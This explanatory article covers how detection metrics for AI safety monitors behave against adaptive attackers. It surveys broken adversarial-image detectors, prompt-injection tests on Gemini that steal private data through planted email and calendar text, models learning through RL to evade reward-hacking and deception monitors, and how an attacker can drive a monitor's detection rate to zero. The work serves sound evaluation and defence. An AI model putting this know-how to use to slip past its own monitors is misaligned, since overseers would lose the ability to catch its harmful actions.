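# Performance metrics for safety monitors facing an adaptive adversary

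## What does a safety monitor do, and how is its performance measured?

A safety monitor is a program that runs alongside an AI system and gives each input, output or action a suspicion score. When the score reaches a threshold, the monitor flags the case, which triggers a response such as withholding an answer or calling in a person. AI companies run monitors because the models they guard, mostly large language models that write text and operate other software, sometimes help with harmful requests or take harmful actions on their own despite being trained not to. Developers usually describe a monitor's quality with one or two numbers measured on a fixed collection of attacks. Doctors use the same numbers for diagnostic tests, but patients rarely try to evade a test, whereas people attacking an AI system can change what they send once they see how the monitor reacts.

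### Scores, thresholds and flags

The simplest monitors score a prompt before the model answers it, or an answer before it reaches the user. Some score the two together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They prefer it because some answers look harmless when read without the question.

For an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, the monitor scores a transcript of instructions, written reasoning, commands and results. The monitor's performance depends partly on how much of the transcript it gets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of the company's models, compares monitors given only the model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. When OpenAI instructed the model to carry out hidden sabotage in a test environment, monitors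 with access to the actions detected it clearly more often than monitors with only the reasoning.

The score can come from a text monitor, a second language model that reads the guarded model's inputs and outputs, or from a probe, a small classifier whose input is the guarded model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while producing text). Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe with about 350,000 parameters to detect people using a model for cyberattacks. It gives a score between 0 and 1 after every token (a word or a piece of one). With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of the benign transcripts in a validation set, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in transcripts held back from training. A text monitor under the same limit caught 72.7%.

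A monitor produces thousands of scores on a long transcript, but the operator needs one decision. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study the simplest rule in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, which is to raise an alarm at the first step where the score crosses the threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates how false alarms add up over a task under this rule. If each step of a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, a ten-step task has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, chance of at least one false alarm. A false alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per message, per step or per task.

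Systems respond to flags in different ways, and the harm from a wrong flag varies too. In some of OpenAI's higher-risk uses, a probe that fires pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, and the system blocks the reply only if it is. Another monitor looks for agents acting outside their instructions and can pause or end the conversation. Inside the company, the most serious alarms page the security team. Accounts that reach a set level of risk may go to deeper automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer, and OpenAI may suspend or ban them. The Anthropic system of Cunningham and colleagues uses a probe that takes little compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, a tolerable rate because escalating a request does not refuse it. The system as a whole flagged 0.05% of traffic.

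### The measures

For example, suppose that scores are normally distributed with mean 0 for benign cases and mean 3 for known attacks, both with standard deviation 1, and that the operator sets the threshold at 2.33.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the monitor flags. Here it is 75%, and the miss rate is the remaining 25%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that the monitor flags, here 1%. Both rates follow from the normal distribution. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, a threshold t gives FPR = 1 − Φ(t) and TPR = 1 − Φ(t − 3). Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

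| Threshold | FPR | TPR | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 91% | 9% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 25% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% | 54% |

The ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic) plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies, so each row of the table is one point on it. The area under the curve, or AUROC, condenses the whole curve into a number that no longer depends on a threshold. It equals the probability that a random attack scores above a random benign case, with ties counting half. Writing S⁺ for the score of the attack and S⁻ for the score of the benign case,

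AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻).

If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two benign cases score 0.4 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in three of the four attack-benign pairs and ties in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. In the running example, the difference between an attack's score and a benign score is normal with mean 3 and variance 2, so the AUROC is Φ(3/√2) = 0.983.

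Even without an adversary, a high AUROC does not guarantee a useful detection rate at a false alarm rate the operator can tolerate. Gao tested a probe on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in the material that an agent reads, and the probe reached an AUROC of 0.922. With the threshold set for false alarms on no more than 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe run. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC was calculated on single runs while the false alarm limit applied to ten runs of the same case together, and 38 cases is a small sample, but the result could not have been predicted from the AUROC alone. *PSA*, a forum post about metrics in alignment research, recommends reporting the TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The detectors that prompted the post all had AUROCs of roughly 97% to 99%, too close to help much in choosing between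 them.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are attacks. Unlike the rates above, it depends on the base rate, which is the share of all monitored cases that are attacks. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are attacks, a base rate of 1%. At the threshold of 2.33, the monitor would flag 75 of those attacks and 99 of the 9,900 benign cases, so precision would be 75/174, or 43%. Precision falls quickly as attacks get rarer.

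Calibration applies to monitors that output a probability. Such a monitor is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 in 100 of the cases to which it gives 30% turn out to be harmful. The scores in the running example are not probabilities, but Bayes' rule can convert them given an assumed base rate. With a base rate of 1%, a score of 3 corresponds to a probability of about 48%. Engineers also speak of "calibrating" a threshold when they choose it to meet a false alarm limit, as Alfano and colleagues do, but this does not ensure that the monitor's probabilities are well calibrated.

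### Adaptive adversaries

Every detection rate is measured on some set of attacks. In a static evaluation, the evaluators collect or generate the attacks without regard to the monitor under test. OpenAI ran a similar test on GPT-6 Astra, without the surrounding monitors, using a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers had written to get past earlier GPT models. Two earlier models refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI notes is expected because the prompts were aimed at earlier models.

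Replaying recorded attacks has the same limitation, even when the attackers were skilled. Alfano and colleagues ran their probe over attacks from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The attackers had adapted to the guarded model, and the researchers estimate that the probe would have cut their success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But recorded attackers cannot react to being flagged, so the estimate does not account for what they would have tried next.

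An adaptive adversary chooses its attacks in response to the monitor. This idea has a long history in research on adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a machine learning system err. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider an evaluation against non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility". They ask evaluators to state a threat model, which describes what the adversary wants, knows and can do. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the adversary has the model and all its parameters, to black-box access, where it can only send queries. Feedback also varies. An attacker who sees only a verdict learns whether an attempt failed, while one who sees a numerical score also learns by how much. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the adversary knows how the defence works, because a design that many people build and use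 is hard to keep secret.

For AI monitors, adaptation can come from people, which is the familiar case, or from automated search or training. An ordinary user knows little about the monitor and learns from each attempt only whether the answer came through, and an account ban stops them from learning even that. Red-teamers, who attack a system at its owner's request, often get more information. OpenAI's outside testers had feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards, and much of its internal testing used the model's private reasoning and the company's unpublished safeguard policies. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that people spent 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's system and made about 198,000 attempts. Those attempts uncovered one serious vulnerability.

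Automated search replaces the human attacker with a program that proposes an attack, observes the response and revises the attack. Whoever runs the search decides what information the program gets. Because the program receives one response per query, the natural measure of its strength is the number of queries it is allowed. Alfano and colleagues set a language model agent to work on 100 harmful cyber objectives against their guarded model, whose defences stayed fixed. The agent achieved half of the objectives with 30 queries per objective, while an earlier automated method needed 131 to achieve half. One measured part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming used about 200,000 GPU-hours to run the model under attack, not counting the attackers' own computation.

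Training can adapt a model to a monitor with no attacker involved. In reinforcement learning, each of a model's outputs earns a reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more common. If developers subtract reward whenever a monitor flags an output, training also selects for low suspicion scores, whether or not the underlying behaviour improves. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied this in a small open model on tasks whose grading had loopholes. The model had no description of the monitor and no access to its workings, but training drew on many outputs. In two of the three tasks, the model produced 256 outputs at each of 400 training steps, which comes to about 100,000.

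Developers control how much each of those outputs reveals by choosing whether to make the penalty follow the score, apply it only above the threshold, or drop flagged outputs from training. Wong and colleagues found that more informative interventions suppressed cheating better but also taught evasion more often, and that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success during training. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well as or better than real ones of equal or higher accuracy, presumably because random errors have no pattern for the model to learn. Evasion is not inevitable, since in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), training models against a deception detector produced honest models under some settings and concealment under others.

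### Where the benign and harmful cases come from

Developers can sample benign cases from ordinary use. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the predecessor of the Anthropic system above, researchers drew 5,000 random conversations from the company's chat service and found that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The newer system's 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic. A flag rate on real traffic is not strictly an FPR, since the traffic contains some attacks, but when attacks are rare it can't be much lower than the FPR.

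Sampling works here because ordinary users are not trying to raise or lower their scores. Gao shows that with as few as 59 independent benign cases, one can set a threshold and be 95% confident that the FPR is at most 5%, provided that future cases come from the same distribution. If the distribution changes, the FPR can exceed its target even though nobody is trying to raise it. In the AgentDojo test, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0%.

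Attackers choose the harmful inputs a monitor faces. *Constitutional Classifiers* sets its thresholds to maximize TPR on a collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse) while keeping false positives on ordinary chats and test questions under fixed limits. The resulting TPR depends on both the monitor and that collection. Adding more jailbreaks of the same kind makes the estimate more precise, but doesn't show how the monitor would perform against an attack policy outside the collection. Random testing can also miss rare failures that an adversary would deliberately look for. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure.

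In the running example, the benign mean of 0 and the 1% FPR stay the same as long as ordinary use does. The attack mean of 3 describes the attacks that were known when it was measured, and an attacker can use others. However, evading the monitor may make an attack less useful to the attacker. Two evasion techniques that Cunningham and colleagues examined cut the attacked model's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

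## What happened to published detection results when attackers adapted?

Spam filters are an early example of detection results that did not last. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) recounts that simple statistical filters worked well at first, but spammers soon learned to write messages that got past them. Engineers updated the filters, and the spammers changed their messages again. The first test results were accurate for the spam of the time, but it was a mistake to expect them to hold after deployment. That mistake came from assuming, as nearly all machine learning does, that the data do not depend on the classifier.

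Earlier methods could handle gradual changes in data, but not changes made in response to the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues therefore modelled filtering as a game in which the spammer loses something with every change to a message and gains something if the message gets through. The spammer's best strategy is to find the changes that bring the message below the filter's threshold with the smallest loss, and to make them only if that loss is less than the gain. For example, a spammer will not edit an email so heavily that it stops selling the product. In experiments, a filter designed to anticipate this strategy did much better than a standard one. However, the model assumes that each side knows what the other stands to lose, which is unlikely in practice.

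### Ten detectors of adversarial images

By 2017 researchers had proposed many ways to make image classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, but most did not work. Some turned to detection, which seemed easier. A monitor would check each image for signs of manipulation and reject the suspicious ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten such detectors from seven papers, using MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object).

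Carlini and Wagner first tested the ten detectors with a strong existing attack that made no attempt to avoid detection. Six did much worse against even this attack than their designers believed. One had caught 99% of the images made with simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%. The original evaluation had relied on attacks that were too weak, but some of the gap may come from the rebuilt version, because this detector was hard to train.

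In the second round, the attacker knew everything about the detector and chose images that would fool both it and the classifier. The attacker got past all ten detectors. One had caught 98.5% of the attacks on MNIST in the first round, but in the second the attacker succeeded on every image. The attacker had to alter the images only about 10% more on average than before. With success rates this high, the amount of alteration is a better way to compare detectors than the success rate. By that measure, five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

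The choice of images caused a different kind of error. One detector scored well on MNIST by relying on a statistical difference between natural and altered images. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to how the digits had been prepared, which left the borders of natural images almost always blank, while the borders of altered images usually were not. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank borders.

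The most robust of the ten detectors switches off random parts of the classifier and flags an image when the resulting predictions disagree. It had caught 96% of older attacks on MNIST at an FPR below 1%. Carlini and Wagner's first attack against it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a partly successful defence. But they had set up the attack incorrectly, and a corrected version succeeded 98% of the time. They still consider this the only detector that is not completely broken, because on CIFAR-10 the attacker had to alter images about five times as much as without it, although people still could not see the alterations.

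Carlini and Wagner ask detector designers to report at least the TPR at an FPR of 1%, and preferably a full ROC curve. This makes results easier to compare, but a ROC curve measured on weak attacks doesn't show how well the detector handles stronger ones.

### Tests that failed for the wrong reason

Within a year, many designers were testing their defences against strong attacks with full access to the model. Such attacks usually follow the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. The designers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker with full knowledge, but gave no mathematical proof for any of them.

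Seven of the nine defences had gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. The designers' own attacks relied on those gradients, so they failed even though images that fooled the classifier existed. Athalye and colleagues built attacks that avoided this problem. Six of the seven defences, each tested on its own, then classified between 0% and 9% of the attacked images correctly, and the seventh classified 55% correctly.

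A failed attack can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is faulty, and some symptoms point to a faulty attack. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can do everything that an attacker without them can, so white-box attacks should never do worse than black-box ones. Allowing larger changes to the image should never lower the success rate. With no limit on the changes, the attack should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the image with another. If an evaluation breaks any of these rules, the attack needs fixing before anyone can interpret the result.

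*Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) uses a toy cipher to explain why testing against even a powerful fixed attack proves little. If a cipher shifts each letter forward by 13 places and the known attack shifts each letter back by 13, changing the cipher's shift to 14 defeats the attack without making the cipher more secure. Carlini also objects to a comparison he found common in the literature, in which a new defence that is 90% effective against fixed attacks appears to beat an older one that is 10% effective against adaptive attacks. The two percentages measure different things, and a defence that nobody has attacked properly will usually score higher.

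### Advice, and thirteen more defences

In a 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist. Besides the checks above, they tell evaluators to attack the complete system, including any detector, and to avoid testing only with attacks that the designers used in training. They ask for a ROC curve for defences that reject inputs. They also ask researchers not to cite the 2017 study by Carlini and Wagner as support for assuming an attacker unaware of the detector. That study tested such attackers only to show that some detectors failed even against them.

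For evaluations that use several attacks, the guide's checklist calls for the worst result on each image, averaged over the images, instead of the average result of the worst attack. If two attacks each fool a classifier on a different half of the images, its accuracy is 50% under either attack but zero against an attacker who can choose between them for each image. Similarly, a monitor's TPR against a mixed collection of attacks can be far above its TPR against someone who picks the best attack for each goal.

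The guide warns that following the checklist mechanically guarantees nothing, and evidence soon supported the warning. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested thirteen defences recently published at three leading conferences. Unlike with most of the 2017 detectors, the designers had already tried adaptive attacks on these defences, but all thirteen still failed. The designers had not tuned their attacks carefully enough to the particular defence.

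No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". This is a problem for anyone who wants a standard metric, which needs one procedure that works for every defence. Language model agents like the one Alfano and colleagues used now revise attacks in response to a defence without human help. But an agent's failure to break a defence is also hard to interpret, since the agent may have missed an attack that works.

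### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020) tried to standardise as much of the process as they could. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model and dataset. Three of the attacks use gradients and one does not. Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed on, and an image counts as safe only if all four fail. This gives the worst result on each image, as the 2019 guide recommends. The fixed settings also remove the temptation for designers to leave an attack badly tuned when it fails against their own defence.

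AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2021). The leaderboard ranks classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of images a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each image within a fixed limit. On the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For almost all of the models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported.

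RobustBench excludes some defences so that a single standard test is fair: classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, classifiers with random components, and classifiers that run an optimisation each time they process an image. These features often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. The benchmark is reliable partly because it excludes these defences, which are the hardest to evaluate. A good AutoAttack result on one of them would be weak evidence of robustness.

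Even among the permitted models, AutoAttack sometimes overestimates robustness. Croce and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when the gradient-free attack succeeds on many images that the gradient attacks missed. For one such model, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 18.5%, and running the gradient-free attack from more starting points reduced it to 7.4%. The leaderboard accepts results from outside attackers and shows the lowest known accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure. This also discourages defences that beat only AutoAttack.

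### From a good detector to a good classifier

Detectors had no equivalent of the standard benchmark for classifiers. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that any robust detector can be used to build a robust classifier, so results for classifiers offer a check on claims about detectors. If a paper's detection results imply a classifier far better than any yet built, there is good reason to doubt those results.

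Suppose that a system either labels an image or rejects it as suspicious. Call it robust up to a distance ε on an image if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. The distance can be any measure of how much two images differ, as long as going from one image to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Tramèr uses this system to build a classifier that never rejects and withstands alterations up to ε/2:

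1. Run the system on the altered image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that the system accepts, and use the label it gives there.

The search always finds an image within ε/2 of the altered one that the system accepts, because the original is such an image. The search might find a different image, but that image is still within ε of the original, because both are at most ε/2 from the altered one. Any label the system gives within ε of the original is correct. A similar argument in coding theory shows that a code able to detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

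Nobody could run this search on a real neural network in a reasonable time, so the construction is no use as a practical classifier. It works as a plausibility check. If a paper reports an FPR and a miss rate at the same threshold, then

robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − (FPR + miss rate + ordinary error rate).

One CIFAR-10 detector had an ordinary error rate of 5%, a miss rate of at most 19% and an FPR of at most 20%, for alterations up to a distance of 4. The three add up to 44%, so its claimed robust accuracy was at least 56%. The theorem implies that a classifier could reach 56% for alterations up to a distance of 2, but the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

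He applied the check to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claims implied a classifier far better than the best available. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks but treated the results as covering all attacks. Others had used adaptive attacks that were probably too weak. The paper on the design just described also reported a miss rate of at most 5% on MNIST for alterations larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed alterations that large can turn one digit into another, which no detector could reliably catch.

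The check does not prove that a detector fails, because the implied classifier needs an enormous amount of computation, and computation on that scale might make robust classification easier. Tramèr doubts it, because the evidence suggests that a shortage of training data limits robust classifiers. Results with mathematical guarantees fit his view. The best classifier with a guarantee had a robust accuracy of 39% up to a distance of 4/255, which by the reverse of the theorem implies a detector with 39% up to 8/255. The best actual detector with a guarantee reached 37%.

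Tramèr could not check papers that reported only an area under the ROC curve, because the formula needs an FPR and a miss rate at one threshold. His proof also needs a proper distance between inputs, and he notes that there is none for attacks that cover part of an image with a patch. Attacks on language models have no agreed distance either, since two requests for the same harmful help can have no words in common. The check therefore does not apply directly to text monitors, and there is no similar record of robust text classifiers to compare them with.

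### Testing the attack

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test of whether an attack was strong enough for its failure to be informative, rather than whether a defence's result is plausible. The test runs the attack on a modified model that is certain to have a weakness. The 2019 guide had already suggested trying new attacks on defences known to be broken, but this test uses a model that closely resembles the one under evaluation.

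A neural network usually computes internal features and passes them to a final layer that chooses the label. Zimmermann and colleagues keep the features and replace the final layer. They train the new layer to separate slightly altered copies of an image from copies altered by the full permitted amount. The new layer puts the second group in a different class from the original, so every image in that group is an adversarial example, and a good attack should find at least one. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds one, and an attack needs 0.95 to pass. As a control, they also try random alterations, and if these succeed often, the test is too easy.

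The researchers applied the test to evaluations of thirteen defences, all of which were less robust than reported. Eleven of the evaluations failed. Among those eleven defences were two that nobody had yet broken, so the researchers looked for flaws in their evaluations. In one, which had a test score of 0.04, a programming error let part of the model change during the attack. Fixing the error and running a longer attack cut the defence's accuracy from 60% to at most 1%. The other defence was a detector, and its designers had used an attack that tried to fool only the classifier. That attack had a test score of 0.26. An attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to at most 12%, at a false positive rate of 5%.

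Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the researchers aimed a sound attack away from the classifier's own prediction instead of the true label, so on some images it corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, random alterations succeeded on more than three quarters of the images, which suggests that the test was too easy. Passing is therefore weaker evidence than failing. Four of the improved attacks failed the test and still broke their targets, so an attack that fails can still be useful. Failing means only that if such an attack finds nothing, that result is not reassuring.

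### The same pattern in language models

Research on language models has repeated many of these errors. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models against instructions planted in emails and calendar entries. Attackers plant these instructions to make the model send them a user's private information. The attack success rate is the share of test conversations in which it does. The researchers tested the models without the additional safeguards used in Google's products.

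The researchers first tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0, four of which were monitors that detect attacks. In the static test, they developed attacks against the undefended model and replayed them against each defence. In the adaptive test, they developed the attacks with the defence switched on. Three automated attack methods and eight defences gave 24 comparisons, and in 16 of them the adaptive attack did at least as well as the static one. In the other eight, the static attack did better, probably because the defence gave the automated search poor feedback without stopping the attacks. Athalye and colleagues had found a similar effect in image classifiers. An evaluator should therefore run both tests and use whichever result is worse for the defence.

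For Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind trained the model itself on examples of planted instructions and safe responses. The researchers then replayed 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate had been 92% on the old model and was 18% on the new one. Had they stopped there, they write, they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. New attacks, developed against each model in turn, gave these success rates for stealing a passport number:

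| Where the attacker plants the text | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success fell by about 47 percentage points on average, so the training did help. But an attacker can choose the best method, and with it the calendar attack still succeeded almost every time. The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain part of the difference. The 18% comes from a broader set of tools and private data than the table, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, the static test alone did not show that any attack would succeed 94.6% of the time.

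*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve published defences for language models. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

### Results that held up

Some published results have held up, mostly those from adversarial training. In this method, developers attack the current version of the model on each batch of training images, then train it to label the altered images correctly. Athalye and colleagues tested one such model in 2018. It correctly labelled 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, and their attacks did not invalidate its designers' claims. Four years later, Zimmermann and colleagues wrote that only adversarial training and its variants had "stood the test of time". They excluded defences with mathematical guarantees from this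 comparison, as those were less robust.

Later attacks sometimes change a published result very little. In April 2026 the top entry for CIFAR-10 on the RobustBench leaderboard, an adversarially trained model from 2024, had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, and no later attack had lowered it. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 kinds of object, a later attack had lowered the leading model's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%.

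The second entry on the CIFAR-10 list adds an extra component to the leading model. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, an apparent gain of about 1.6 percentage points. Attacks adapted to the extra component reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the original model. On CIFAR-100, adapted attacks reduced accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%. In both cases, they removed the gain from the extra component but not the accuracy gained through adversarial training.

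These numbers last longer for several reasons. The attacks used in training respond to the model as it changes, so the designers have faced an adaptive attacker from the start. The gradients stay useful, so standard attacks work properly and their failures are informative. The designers whose model Athalye and colleagues tested had also run all the checks for faulty attacks described above. Finally, the claims cover only alterations of a stated size and already include a high failure rate, so a later attack is less likely to refute them.

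Adversarial training can still produce misleading results if the training attack is weak, because the model may learn only to make that attack fail. When done well, it still holds up in tests, but it scales poorly to larger models, does not carry over to other kinds of attack and reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a 2026 paper that summarises the record. The leading CIFAR-10 model labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, 20 percentage points more than under attack. Planted instructions have no size limit comparable to the limit on pixel changes, which may be one reason Gemini 2.5's adversarial training stopped some attack methods much better than others.

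A simple warning after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal private information, kept attack success rates low in Google DeepMind's adaptive tests. The strongest calendar attack succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning suits their test scenario, in which the attacker needs only one extra action from the model, and may work less well against multi-step attacks. It could also stop the model from sharing private information when the user wants it to.

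## What does AUROC mean once the attacker has optimised against the monitor?

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen benign case. When attackers adapt, the attacks are drawn from their new policy, so an AUROC measured on older attacks no longer applies. The new AUROC depends on which attacks they choose, but the lowest AUROC they can force depends only on the monitor, the benign cases and the attacks available to them.

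### The lowest AUROC an attacker can force

Each attack has a percentile among the benign scores, which is the share of benign cases that score lower, with ties counting half. For an attack a with score s(a), the percentile is

r(a) = P(S⁻ < s(a)) + ½ P(S⁻ = s(a)).

AUROC is the average of the percentile r(a) over the attacks. In the small example from the earlier definition of AUROC, the two benign cases scored 0.4 and 0.1. The attack that scored 0.9 has a percentile of 100% and the attack that scored 0.4 has a percentile of 75%, so the AUROC is 0.875. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) express AUROC as one minus the average FPR an operator would get by setting the threshold at each attack's score in turn.

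The percentiles depend on the monitor and the benign cases, which the attacker does not control. The attacker controls how often each attack occurs. If a policy π uses attack a with probability π(a), then

AUROC(π) = Σ π(a) r(a).

AUROC is linear in the attack distribution, so the AUROC for a mixture of two attack policies is the weighted average of their separate AUROCs. A test set that mixes old and new attacks can therefore hide a serious weakness. If known attacks give an AUROC of 0.983 and adapted attacks give 0.76, a test set with 95% known attacks and 5% adapted ones gives 0.972.

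A weighted average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so the attacker minimises AUROC by always using the attack with the lowest percentile. Percentiles never fall as scores rise, so this is the lowest-scoring feasible attack, where "feasible" means that the attacker can carry it out and it still achieves the harmful goal. The worst-case AUROC is that attack's percentile among benign scores:

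worst-case AUROC = the minimum of r(a) over all feasible attacks a.

In the small example, the worst-case AUROC is 0.75, however well the monitor does against the other attacks. Developers can raise that figure only by making the monitor score the lowest-scoring attack higher relative to benign cases, and they can't raise it much if that attack closely resembles ordinary use.

Some attackers have several goals and cannot swap one for another. If the goals occur in fixed proportions, the same argument applies to each goal separately, and the worst-case AUROC is the average of each goal's lowest percentile, weighted by those proportions. In practice, evaluators may have missed lower-scoring attacks, so the percentiles they calculate may be too high.

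### The worst-case ROC curve is a step

Suppose that the monitor is deterministic, so that it always gives the same input the same score, and that the attacker always uses the lowest-scoring feasible attack, with score s*. If the threshold is above s*, the monitor misses every attack. If the threshold is at or below s*, it flags every attack. The TPR is therefore 0 until the threshold falls to s*, and 1 from then on. On the ROC curve, the jump occurs at

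FPR* = P(S⁻ ≥ s*).

Without ties, the area under this step is 1 − FPR*, which equals the percentile of the attack, as it should.

No policy can produce a lower TPR at any threshold than always submitting the lowest-scoring feasible attack, because whenever the monitor flags that attack, it also flags all the others. The attacker therefore does not need to know the threshold. An attacker who does know it can use any feasible attack that scores below it. With several fixed goals, the ROC curve becomes a staircase with up to one step per goal, and a monitor with random scores or thresholds can turn a step into a slope.

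The useful number is the FPR at which the step occurs. A worst-case AUROC of 0.95 means the operator must flag 5% of benign cases to catch the attack, and catches nothing at any lower FPR. An ordinary AUROC of 0.95 does not imply this, since it may come from a mixture of easy and hard attacks. For an operator who can tolerate an FPR of 1%, the detection rate stays at 0% as the worst-case AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.98, then reaches 100% at 0.99.

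### Adapted attacks in the running example

In the running example, benign scores average 0, known attacks average 3, and the threshold of 2.33 gives an FPR of 1%. Suppose attackers adapt and their mean score falls to 1, while the standard deviation stays at 1. This spread would fit attackers who can lower their scores in general but cannot control each one exactly. The AUROC is then Φ(1/√2) = 0.76, and the TPR at the old threshold is 1 − Φ(2.33 − 1), or 9.2%.

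Suppose instead that the attackers have a single attack that always scores 1.0. The AUROC is Φ(1) = 0.84, but the monitor catches nothing at the threshold of 2.33. The table also includes an attack that always scores 2.3, just below the threshold.

| Attack scores | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 16% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, mean 3 | 0.983 | 75% | 91% | 98% |
| Adapted attacks, mean 1 | 0.760 | 9.2% | 26% | 50% |
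| Always 1.0 | 0.841 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always 2.3 | 0.989 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The monitor has a higher AUROC against the attack that always scores 1.0 than against the varied attacks, even though it catches some of the varied attacks and never catches the one that always scores 1.0. This happens because benign scores are most crowded around 0. An attack whose score drops from 1 to 0 falls 34 percentile points among the benign scores, while one whose score rises from 1 to 2 gains only 14. Many of the varied attacks score very low, which pulls down their average percentile. The monitor misses an attack that scores 0 and one that scores 1, so the difference between them doesn't matter to the operator.

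The attack that always scores 2.3 gives an even more misleading result. It cuts the monitor's TPR at an FPR of 1% from 75% to zero, yet AUROC rises from 0.983 for known attacks to 0.989. Someone who tracked only AUROC would conclude that the monitor had improved slightly. An attacker who knows the threshold has no reason to push the score further below it.

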